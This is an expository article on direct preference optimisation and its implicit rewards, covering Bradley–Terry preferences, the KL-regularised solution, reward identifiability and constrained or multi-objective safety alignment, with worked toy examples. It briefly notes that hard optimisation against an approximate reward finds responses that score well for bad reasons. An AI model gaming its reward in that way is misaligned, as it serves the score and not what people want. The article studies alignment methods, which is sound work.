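# Implicit rewards from direct preference optimisation and their use in constrained and multi-objective alignment

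## Preference data, reward models and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It adjusts the model's probabilities directly, without a separate model to score responses. DPO relies on an equation that links a score for responses to the probabilities of the best model under that score. The equation can be used in both directions, so a model fine-tuned with DPO also defines a scoring rule, called its implicit reward. This rule compares the probability that the fine-tuned model gives a response with the probability that the original model gave it. Researchers use implicit rewards to combine models trained for different goals, such as helpfulness and safety, and to hold a new model to a safety requirement without training a dedicated safety scorer.

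DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the modern form of RLHF to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games and the program trained on those comparisons. Researchers applied the technique to language models from 2019, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. RLHF first fits a scoring model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) merged these two steps into one. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course based on the textbook, it took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings with which DPO worked well. As of September 2026, Lambert considers DPO and its relatives slightly behind reinforcement learning in performance, but says they are still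 widely used because they are much simpler to run.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y to any prompt x. This distribution is the policy, written π(y|x). The reference model, π_ref, is the policy from which fine-tuning starts, usually a model already trained to follow instructions using examples of good answers. It does not change during fine-tuning, so the new policy can always be compared with it.

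A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A person may rate the responses, though Lambert notes that a strong language model now rates them in most of the popular datasets for DPO.

In a toy example, someone asks about mixing sleeping pills and alcohol, and the model has only three possible responses. Each response has a probability under the reference model, a helpfulness score r and a safety score g.

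| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness r | Safety g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers without a warning | 0.5 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0 |
| B: answers with a warning | 0.3 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 |
| C: refuses | 0.2 | 0 | ln 8 ≈ 2.079 |

(The scores are logarithms only because that keeps the arithmetic clean.) Nobody observes r or g in practice. Developers observe choices, and they need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Almost all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from match results. It makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

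P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give even odds. In the example, a judge of helpfulness prefers A to B with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and A to C with probability 4/5. A judge of safety prefers C to A with probability 8/9. The model allows for disagreement and noise, since the better response wins more often but not always. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding the same number to every response's reward for a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons alone can therefore show that B is safer than A, but not whether B is safe.

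An explicit reward model is a separate model trained to produce these scores. Lambert describes the standard design as a language model with a small added final layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

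### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step is to find the policy with the highest average reward. In the toy case that policy would always give response A. With a real reward model it would be worse, because the model only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation tends to find responses that score well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

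maximise E[r(x,y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of responses drawn from the new policy π, averaged over prompts. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π assigns more probability to responses that the reference model rarely gives. The KL strength β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that the penalty also preserves variety in the model's output.

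This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. Write the KL divergence out as an average and divide the whole objective by −β. The task is now to minimise the average, over responses from π, of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that. What remains is a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the distribution in the denominator:

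π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for a response is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by the normalising constant Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over every response, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

With β = 1 in the example, the exponential factors for helpfulness are 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 2.0, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to Z = 2.8. Dividing by Z gives the optimal helpfulness policy (0.714, 0.214, 0.071). For safety, the factors are 1, 4 and 8, the products are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6, and Z is 3.3, so the optimal safety policy is (0.152, 0.364, 0.485).

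The helpfulness policy does not always choose the best response, A, because the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Always answering A gives a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of 0.693, for a net value of 0.693. Staying with the reference model gives a reward of 0.901 and no penalty. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.139 and a penalty of 0.109, for a net value of 1.030. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The probability of A is 0.616 at β = 2 and 0.851 at β = 0.5.

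### From the solution to the DPO loss

For a real model, the solution is exact but hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. RLHF avoids computing this sum by using reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimisation, which samples responses, scores them and updates the policy to favour the better ones. The usual version needs an extra model to estimate expected reward, in addition to the policy, the reference model and the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting memory use and unstable training among the main reasons for the search for alternatives.

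DPO avoids Z(x) by a different route. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the optimal policy, the reference model and a term β log Z(x). Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training, π_θ, where the optimal policy stood, and chose the parameters θ that make the recorded preferences most likely:

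L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

The first log-ratio measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference model, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first log-ratio increases relative to the second. The function σ converts their difference, scaled by β, into the probability that a judge would make the recorded choice, and the negative logarithm makes the loss larger when that probability is low. E is the average over the preference pairs. The loss does not include a reward model, and training does not require sampling responses.

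Before the first step π_θ equals π_ref, so every log-ratio is zero, every recorded choice has probability 1/2 and the loss is ln 2. Each step then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight that grows as the scaled log-ratios favour the rejected response more. The weight is 2/3 when the chosen response's scaled log-ratio is ln 2 below the rejected one's, and 1/3 when it is ln 2 above. At the optimal helpfulness policy of the example, these updates cancel on average. Its log-ratios for A and B differ by ln 2, so A is preferred with probability 2/3, the rate at which the judges choose it.

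β has moved, too. In RLHF it multiplies a penalty that the training program computes on fresh samples. In DPO it sits inside the loss, and the dataset and β together fix the policy at which training aims. Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as static for this reason. Both methods have the same target in theory, but DPO has to reach it from a fixed collection of responses, many of which may come from other models.

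### When one reward is not enough

Both methods, as described so far, optimise one number. We can see the problem with this by giving each policy in the example an average score on each of the two qualities.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.901 | 0.832 |
| Optimal for helpfulness | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.071 | 1.139 | 0.446 |
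| Optimal for safety | 0.152 | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.462 | 1.512 |

Training for helpfulness cuts average safety almost in half. Training for safety reduces average helpfulness by a similar proportion, and the resulting policy refuses nearly half the time.

Judges asked for a single overall verdict must still weigh conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each judge does so differently. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the case of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where the fuller answer is more helpful and the refusal is more harmless. They had crowdworkers rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also mark each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, add that people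 differ from group to group, which a single reward cannot reflect. Such a reward represents the average labeller, as Zhou and colleagues put it, and many users differ from that average.

Once there are several rewards, somebody has to decide how they trade off. One common formulation maximises a weighted sum:

maximise E[w₁r₁(x,y) + … + w_n r_n(x,y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), with weights that sum to one

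Mathematically, this is the same problem with a different reward, so the solution above still applies. Zhou and colleagues aim to produce a family of policies, one for each choice of weights, from which users can pick. Ideally, the family traces the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without losing on another. The weakness is that the weights trade off rewards whose scales have no natural units. A developer who sets the safety weight to 0.3 does not know how safe the model will be until it has been trained.

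The other formulation fixes the level of safety and lets the exchange rate follow. In Huang and colleagues' version, the new policy must beat the reference model on average safety by a margin of at least b:

maximise E_π[r] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E_π[g] − E_π_ref[g] ≥ b

Here E_π and E_π_ref are averages over responses from the new policy and from the reference model. In the example, the optimal helpfulness policy fails this test even at b = 0. For a suitable weight λ on the safety score g, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with reward r + λg. The developer specifies b in the constrained problem and λ in the unconstrained one.

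Other work sets an absolute limit. Dai and colleagues train a cost model, in which a higher number means more harm, and require the average cost to stay below a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the same kind of constraint next to the KL penalty. The absolute and margin versions are interchangeable if the safety scores are known, but an absolute limit needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone do not provide. Safe and unsafe labels let Dai and colleagues train the cost model so that zero marks the boundary between the two. The margin version does not need a zero, because a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference. It is therefore the natural choice for working from preference data alone.

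Either way, the constraint applies to an average. Dai and colleagues first aimed for every response to every prompt to be harmless, but relaxed this goal because reinforcement learning could not readily enforce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that there is no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the average constraint. A policy can also meet the average and still fail on individual responses. The optimal safety policy in the example exceeds the reference model's average safety by 0.68 but still answers without a warning 15% of the time.

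## What the log-ratio says about the reward, and what it leaves open

The solution of the KL-regularised problem turns a reward into a policy. The same equation also runs backwards. Divide both sides by the reference probability, take logarithms and multiply by β:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It can be computed for any text from just two probabilities, one from each model. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt and impractical to compute, so people drop it when they compute a reward from a policy.

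The helpfulness policy from the example shows what this does to the numbers, with β = 1.

| Response | Helpfulness r | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | r minus log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers without a warning | 1.386 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.357 | 1.030 |
| B: answers with a warning | 0.693 | 0.3 | 0.214 | −0.336 | 1.030 |
| C: refuses | 0 | 0.2 | 0.071 | −1.030 | 1.030 |

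Every log-ratio is lower than the true reward by 1.030, which is log Z, the logarithm of 2.8. The differences are unchanged, so A still scores 0.693 higher than B and 1.386 higher than C.

### One reward from each class

*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Adding 5 to the helpfulness of A, B and C gives an equivalent reward, and so does adding 5 for this prompt and 12 for another. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. They also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each term π_ref exp(r/β) and the sum of these terms, Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels when each term is divided by Z(x).

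The paper's main theorem is that each class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives a reward of this form. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward stays in the class, and the inversion above shows that it equals β log(π/π_ref) when π is the optimal policy.

Each class contains only one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). If two such rewards differed by f(x), their policies would satisfy π′ = π exp(f(x)/β). Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0. DPO therefore selects the member of the class for which Z(x) = 1, without ruling out any Bradley–Terry preferences.

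The theorem assumes that β is positive, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that π can be any distribution. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out, its implicit rewards form a strict subset of all reward functions. The class of reward functions that fits the judges' preferences may have no member in that subset.

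### The missing level

Subtracting β log Z(x) removes the overall level of the reward, which then can't be recovered from the policy. If we average the ratio π/π_ref over responses from the reference model, each ratio gets weight π_ref, so the average is the sum of π over all responses, which is one. In the example, the ratios are 1.429, 0.714 and 0.357, and they average to one with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is one for any policy and any reward, so the ratios contain no information about Z.

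Suppose a second prompt has three responses, all with reward ln 4. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal policy equals the reference model on this prompt, and all three log-ratios are zero. Response A to the first prompt also has reward ln 4, but its log-ratio is 0.357. If the rewards for the second prompt rose to ln 8, the log-ratios would still be zero, and A would have a higher log-ratio than three responses with higher rewards.

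A log-ratio of zero means that a response's reward equals β log Z(x), which *Direct Preference Optimization* describes as the soft value of the reference policy. This soft value is an average of the reward over the reference model's responses, with extra weight on the high ones. For helpfulness it is 1.030, compared with a plain average of 0.901, and it equals the net value that the optimal policy achieved in the previous section. A positive implicit reward thus means that a response is better than what the reference model tends to produce for that prompt, whether that is excellent or terrible.

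This is a serious limitation for safety. The optimal safety policy at β = 1 has log-ratios of −1.194 for A, 0.192 for B and 0.886 for C, so a filter that accepts everything above −0.5 would reject A. But if every response to another prompt is exactly as unsafe as A, all the log-ratios are zero and the same filter accepts every response.

The log-ratio leaves the reward's level for each prompt unknown, but it is enough to rank several responses to one prompt or predict which of two a judge would choose. It can also be used to reweight one prompt's responses, because any constant disappears when the new probabilities are normalised. The margin constraint from the previous section still works too. The log-ratio is not enough to compare scores between prompts, apply an absolute threshold or train on ratings of single responses. *GIFT* (2025) lists the last of these among DPO's drawbacks, since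 a score of 7 out of 10 would have to be matched to a reward that includes the unknown Z(x).

An explicit reward model does not necessarily do better. If it was trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt, the training loss does not determine the overall level of its rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that earlier work shifted rewards to average zero, which made reinforcement learning less noisy. The log-ratio form already includes a shift of this kind.

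Researchers knew about this ambiguity long before DPO, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to work by Kalman in 1964. They study agents that earn a bonus of strength λ for acting randomly, and they assume that λ is known. Their first theorem gives every reward f that would make a given policy π optimal:

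f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here s is the agent's situation, a is its action, s′ is the situation that follows and γ is the weight on future rewards. The function v can be anything, and each choice gives exactly one reward. When a model writes one complete response and stops, no situation follows, so the last term vanishes and the reward is λ log π(a|s) plus an arbitrary function of the prompt. If a KL penalty replaces the randomness bonus, log π becomes the log-ratio and v(s) becomes β log Z(x).

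Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument for this result. The example has three unknown rewards, but the policy's three probabilities sum to one, so only two of them are independent. For any prompt, the policy therefore gives one number too few to determine the rewards.

Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different values of the discount factor γ, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a single constant. Their method relies on separating immediate from future rewards, so it cannot be used when there is only one step.

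*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons between complete trajectories that may begin in different situations determine the total reward up to one constant shared by all starting points. The equivalent for language models would be asking judges whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Preference datasets for DPO pair responses to the same prompt, so each prompt keeps its own unknown constant. Cross-prompt comparisons could fix the levels of an explicit reward model, but a policy would not retain them, because its probabilities sum to one separately for each prompt.

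The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains why the data do not uniquely determine the reward for each token. If we assign any number Φ to each unfinished response and zero to the finished one, then give each token the resulting change in Φ as extra reward, the intermediate values cancel over the whole response. This leaves only −Φ(x), another shift that depends on the prompt alone. Moving reward between tokens in this way changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. A high log-ratio on one token may therefore reflect reward that the response only earns later.

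### The missing scale

The reward enters the optimal policy only through r/β. Doubling both the reward and β gives the same policy, so we cannot recover the size of reward differences from a policy without knowing its β. Published values of β vary widely. *Direct Preference Optimization* used β = 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summarisation, so a log-ratio of 1 corresponds to five times as much reward in summarisation as in dialogue. Its sentiment experiments tried values from 0.05 to 5.

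The scale matters when two objectives are added, although it does not affect a ranking by a single objective. Suppose a developer has the helpfulness policy, trained at β = 1, and a safety policy, trained at β = 0.5, but believes that both used β = 1 and adds their log-ratios with equal weight. The safety log-ratios are twice as large as they should be, so the combined policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r + 2g) instead of π_ref exp(r + g).

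| Combined policy | A: no warning | B: warning | C: refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scale, r + g | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| Safety read at the wrong β, r + 2g | 0.082 | 0.393 | 0.525 |

The model is most likely to answer with a warning when the scale is correct, but with the wrong scale it refuses more than half the time. A reader could not detect the mistake from the two sets of probabilities.

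Multiplying the log-ratio by β restores the units of the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who doesn't know β can estimate it from fresh comparisons by choosing the multiplier that makes the predicted preference rates match the observed ones. The resulting unit depends on how consistently the judges chose. A reward difference of ln 2 means only that judges choose the better response twice as often as the worse one.

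Skalse and colleagues explain that noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind reveal the size of reward differences, because judges make more mistakes when two options are close. Noiseless comparisons reveal essentially only the order. The result relies on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on knowing how noisy the judges are. If safety judges follow a strict checklist, they may choose C over A 64 times out of 65 instead of 8 times out of 9. DPO then learns 2g instead of g, and adding 2g to helpfulness produces the refusing policy in the table even though every β is correct.

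Majority voting also changes the unit of the reward. Suppose three judges compare A and B for helpfulness and the dataset records only the majority verdict. If each judge independently prefers A with probability 2/3, the majority prefers A with probability 20/27, or about 0.74, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0.693 with one judge to 1.050. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that most preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated verdict. Two objectives labelled under different arrangements may have quite different units, in which case giving them equal weights has no obvious meaning.

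Recovering the reward also requires some randomness in the policy, which the KL penalty preserves. Without the penalty, the best helpfulness policy would always give response A, and its probabilities would no longer distinguish B from C. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, for agents in general, a deterministic policy identifies the best action but gives no information about how the others compare.

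### A wrong or missing reference model

The implicit reward uses the reference model from the DPO loss, which need not be the model that generated the training responses. For its dialogue experiments, *Direct Preference Optimization* used a public dataset whose responses came from an unknown model, so the reference was a different model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. In theory, this substitution does not affect the inversion, because the judges' reward does not depend on any reference model. With ideal data, DPO recovers the same reward differences from any reference model that gives every response some probability. The source of the responses does affect how closely training approaches that ideal, which the next section covers.

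Trouble comes from training against one reference model and scoring against another. If the substitute is π′, the log-ratio becomes

log(π*/π′) = r/β − log Z(x) + log(π_ref/π′)

The last term differs between responses, so it does not cancel when they are compared. Suppose someone scores the helpfulness policy against a substitute model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-ratios become 0.020 for A, 0.069 for B and −0.336 for C, and B now appears more helpful than A. These scores are a valid implicit reward for a different problem, in which training starts from the substitute model and produces this policy. A policy is compatible with any reward, given a suitable reference model.

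Developers of published models may not release the checkpoint from which DPO started, which leaves π_ref unavailable. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under realistic changes to their inputs, handles a missing reference by setting π_ref to 1. The score is then the log-probability of the response under the policy. This amounts to treating all responses as equally likely before training, and it adds log π_ref(y|x) to the scaled reward. The added term favours common phrasings over unusual ones. It also penalises long responses, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

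### Ranking by log-ratio and ranking by probability

A correctly trained policy can rank responses in opposite orders by log-ratio and by probability. The safety policy does this at β = 3, where the stronger KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

| Response | Safety g | Reference probability | Optimal probability, β = 3 | Implicit reward, 3 × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers without a warning | 0 | 0.5 | 0.363 | −0.958 |
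| B: answers with a warning | 1.386 | 0.3 | 0.346 | 0.428 |
| C: refuses | 2.079 | 0.2 | 0.291 | 1.121 |

The least safe response, A, is the most probable, and the safest, C, is the least probable. The implicit rewards still have the right order and differences. Training made A less likely and C more likely, but not by enough to reverse their order under the reference model.

Chen and colleagues derive a formula for when the order does change. Let α be the share of judges who prefer y_w to y_l. At the shared optimum of DPO and RLHF,

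π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

For C against A, the reference ratio is 0.4 and α is 8/9, so the second factor at β = 3 is the cube root of 8, which is 2. The product is 0.8, so C remains less likely than A. C would overtake A only if more than 94% of judges preferred it. This threshold falls to 71% at β = 1, which the judges meet, and to 52% at β = 0.1.

Those thresholds come from a mild disagreement between the reference model and the judges. Chen and colleagues measured how often real models give the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of model responses with human preferences, the DPO-trained model Zephyr-7B reached 42%, or 54% after adjusting for length. Their formula gives a median of 99% for a perfectly optimised model, or 98% with the adjustment. These ideal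 figures are probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treats a preference as almost certain when all raters agreed, and Chen and colleagues warn that a few matching votes do not establish this.

They also tracked the rankings during training. In the run they describe in most detail, on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong probability rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios kept widening. DPO was increasing the difference in implicit reward, which is the quantity in its loss.

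Chen and colleagues consider probability rankings the more practical measure, because users receive responses sampled from the policy and not from the log-ratio. This is reasonable for judging a chatbot. For a policy that serves as a scorer, the log-ratio is the relevant quantity, and a ranking accuracy of 42% does not show that the implicit reward is wrong. (How accurate it is, with or without the reference model, is an empirical matter for a later section.)

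### The claim that DPO and RLHF are only conditionally equivalent

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat such reversed rankings as a flaw in DPO's foundations. They argue that its derivation assumes that the optimal RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β

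Their central theorem is that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the data. If the theorem is right, implicit rewards are unreliable whenever the reference model disagrees strongly enough with the judges. The safety policy at β = 3 is a convenient test because it violates the condition for all three pairs.

The inversion passes the test because it uses division and logarithms, neither of which depends on which response is more likely. In the table above, the implicit rewards reproduce every difference in safety. Yang and colleagues agree in their appendix that the substitution holds regardless of which response the policy favours. They object that DPO's loss has its minimum somewhere else.

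To check this, take the pair C and A. DPO's loss depends on m, the implicit reward of C minus that of A. At the optimal RLHF policy, m is ln 8, or 2.079, but C becomes more probable than A only when m exceeds 2.749. The table gives the loss at several values of m, first with the proportions the judges would produce over many labels (8/9 for C and 1/9 for A) and then with all labels favouring C.

| Difference in implicit reward, m | Loss when 8/9 of labels favour C | Loss when all labels favour C |
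|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.313 |
| 2.079 (optimal RLHF policy) | 0.349 | 0.118 |
| 2.749 (C and A equally likely) | 0.367 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.463 | 0.018 |

With the full population of labels, the RLHF policy minimises the loss on the pair A and C, even though it makes A more likely than C. It also minimises the loss on the other two pairs. The theorem therefore does not hold for the population optimum under the Bradley–Terry model.

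The error is in how the proof counts labels. To show that the methods diverge, Yang and colleagues start from the optimal RLHF policy, raise the probability of the preferred response slightly and find that the DPO loss falls. But they count the pair only in the preferred direction, as in the last column of the table, and labels from judges who sometimes choose the other response would push the loss back up. The step also never uses the violated condition, so if it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF differ on every dataset, including those where the other half of the proof concludes that they agree. That half treats the RLHF policy as the maximum-likelihood solution, which requires labels in both directions.

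Other derivations support the unconditional result. Chen and colleagues' formula gives DPO and RLHF the same optimum for any reference model that assigns both responses nonzero probability. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a finite reward exists whenever preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and that unrestricted DPO then reaches the KL-regularised optimal policy for that reward. Even Yang and colleagues, in a later proof, write the DPO optimum as the reference log-ratio plus the reward difference divided by β, which is also their expression for the RLHF optimum.

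Their argument does describe a real problem with finite data. Many datasets contain each pair once, with one label, so the last column of the table applies. The loss keeps falling as m grows, and no finite m minimises it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one judge's choice with a unanimous preference. However, an explicit reward model has the same loss, with its own reward difference in place of m, so it would also push the difference towards infinity if nothing restrained it. Yang and colleagues compare DPO trained on one-sided labels with RLHF that already knows the true reward, so their comparison is more about the information each method has than about the methods themselves.

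They are also right that DPO's updates weaken before they correct a reversed ranking. When C and A become equally likely, an update that favours C has a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' observation that DPO rarely corrects such rankings.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for correct ranking at the optimum, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The differences in log-probability under the reference model have a standard deviation of 46.69, while the average reward difference divided by β is 0.20. The average reward difference is therefore 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry means that judges choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. Either the judges were nearly indifferent, which seems unlikely for a dataset of chosen and rejected responses, or the reward scores were not in Bradley–Terry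 units. With a reward difference of 2, which corresponds to 88% agreement, I would expect a violation rate nearer 30%, if the log-probability differences are roughly normal. That is still a lot of pairs, so the practical concern about probability rankings remains.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They trained it on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires a larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that CPO works better than DPO when the starting model is bad. It does not show that DPO departs from RLHF,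 because the experiment did not include RLHF, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum would also favour rejected responses in the disputed cases.

A policy trained with CPO may well write better responses, but it is less suitable for reuse as a scorer because its log-ratio no longer measures the reward alone. According to the CPO paper's formula, the scaled difference in log-ratios at the optimum equals the reward difference plus the extra margin. This margin grows as the reference probabilities of the two responses shrink, so it varies from pair to pair, and no single constant or change of scale removes it.

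## The conditions under which a trained policy reveals its reward

Any two policies that give every response some probability have a log-ratio. A model fine-tuned on cookery books has one against its starting point, and the cookery model is the optimal policy for that reward, although no judge ever compared anything. Being able to compute an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that it reflects anyone's preferences. The claim that a DPO policy's log-ratio gives the reward behind its data, up to a constant for each prompt, rests on five premises:

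1. Each response has a reward, and judges choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
2. The dataset has enough labels to show how often judges prefer one response to another.
3. The comparisons cover the responses that the implicit reward will later score.
4. Some setting of the model's parameters produces the optimal policy.
5. Training reaches that setting.

If all five conditions hold, training matches the rates at which judges prefer one response to another, and under the Bradley–Terry model those rates determine every difference in reward.

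### A single score behind the judges' choices

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a preference, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference in reward between the two responses. The log-odds of A over C must therefore equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. If judges prefer A to B and B to C with probability 2/3 each, both log-odds are ln 2, so judges must prefer A to C with log-odds of ln 4, or probability 4/5. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure departures from this rule by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. They call the sum the curl of the triangle. Preferences follow Bradley–Terry if and only if the curl is zero for almost every three responses to a prompt.

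Judges can have a consistent order and still fail this test. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 2/3. The curl is ln 2. Given equal numbers of the three comparisons, DPO fits a reward gap of 0.47 between neighbours, which predicts 61% for A over B and for B over C, and 72% for A over C, when the true figure is 67% for all three. If most of the comparisons were between A and C, the gap between those two would fall from 0.94 towards ln 2, or 0.69, so the implicit reward depends on the mix of pairs the developer collected.

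Mixing annotators can hide their preferences. If three equally large groups of judges rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, every judge is consistent, but in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. The log-ratios are then zero, as they would be if every judge were indifferent. Wills and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dong and colleagues that traces part of the error in reward learning to such cycles.

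A milder mixture may be hard to notice. If half the judges in the running example choose by helpfulness and half by safety, B beats A 57% of the time and ties with C. Bradley–Terry then predicts that C also beats A 57% of the time, but the actual figure is 54%. A single reward fits these data quite well, even though it measures neither helpfulness nor safety.

A bigger model does not remove the problem. Wills and colleagues derive an upper bound on DPO's excess loss (the amount above the lowest loss any predictor could reach). Part of this bound shrinks as the network grows, but a term equal to 1/24 of the average squared curl remains. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the curl, provided that preference rates and predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

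Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, even when no reward fits the judges' preferences, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted rates are closest to the judges' rates in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. They tested this by distorting synthetic preferences so that no reward fitted them, while keeping the closest reward unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward came about as near to that closest reward as it did with undistorted preferences, but its predicted preference rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for undistorted preferences.

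Pukdee and colleagues also describe how to construct data that do follow Bradley–Terry, by drawing the chosen response from a "good" generator and the rejected one, independently, from a "bad" generator. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities, which has the same form as an implicit reward. Writing the good response by editing the bad one breaks the independence, which they treat as a warning sign.

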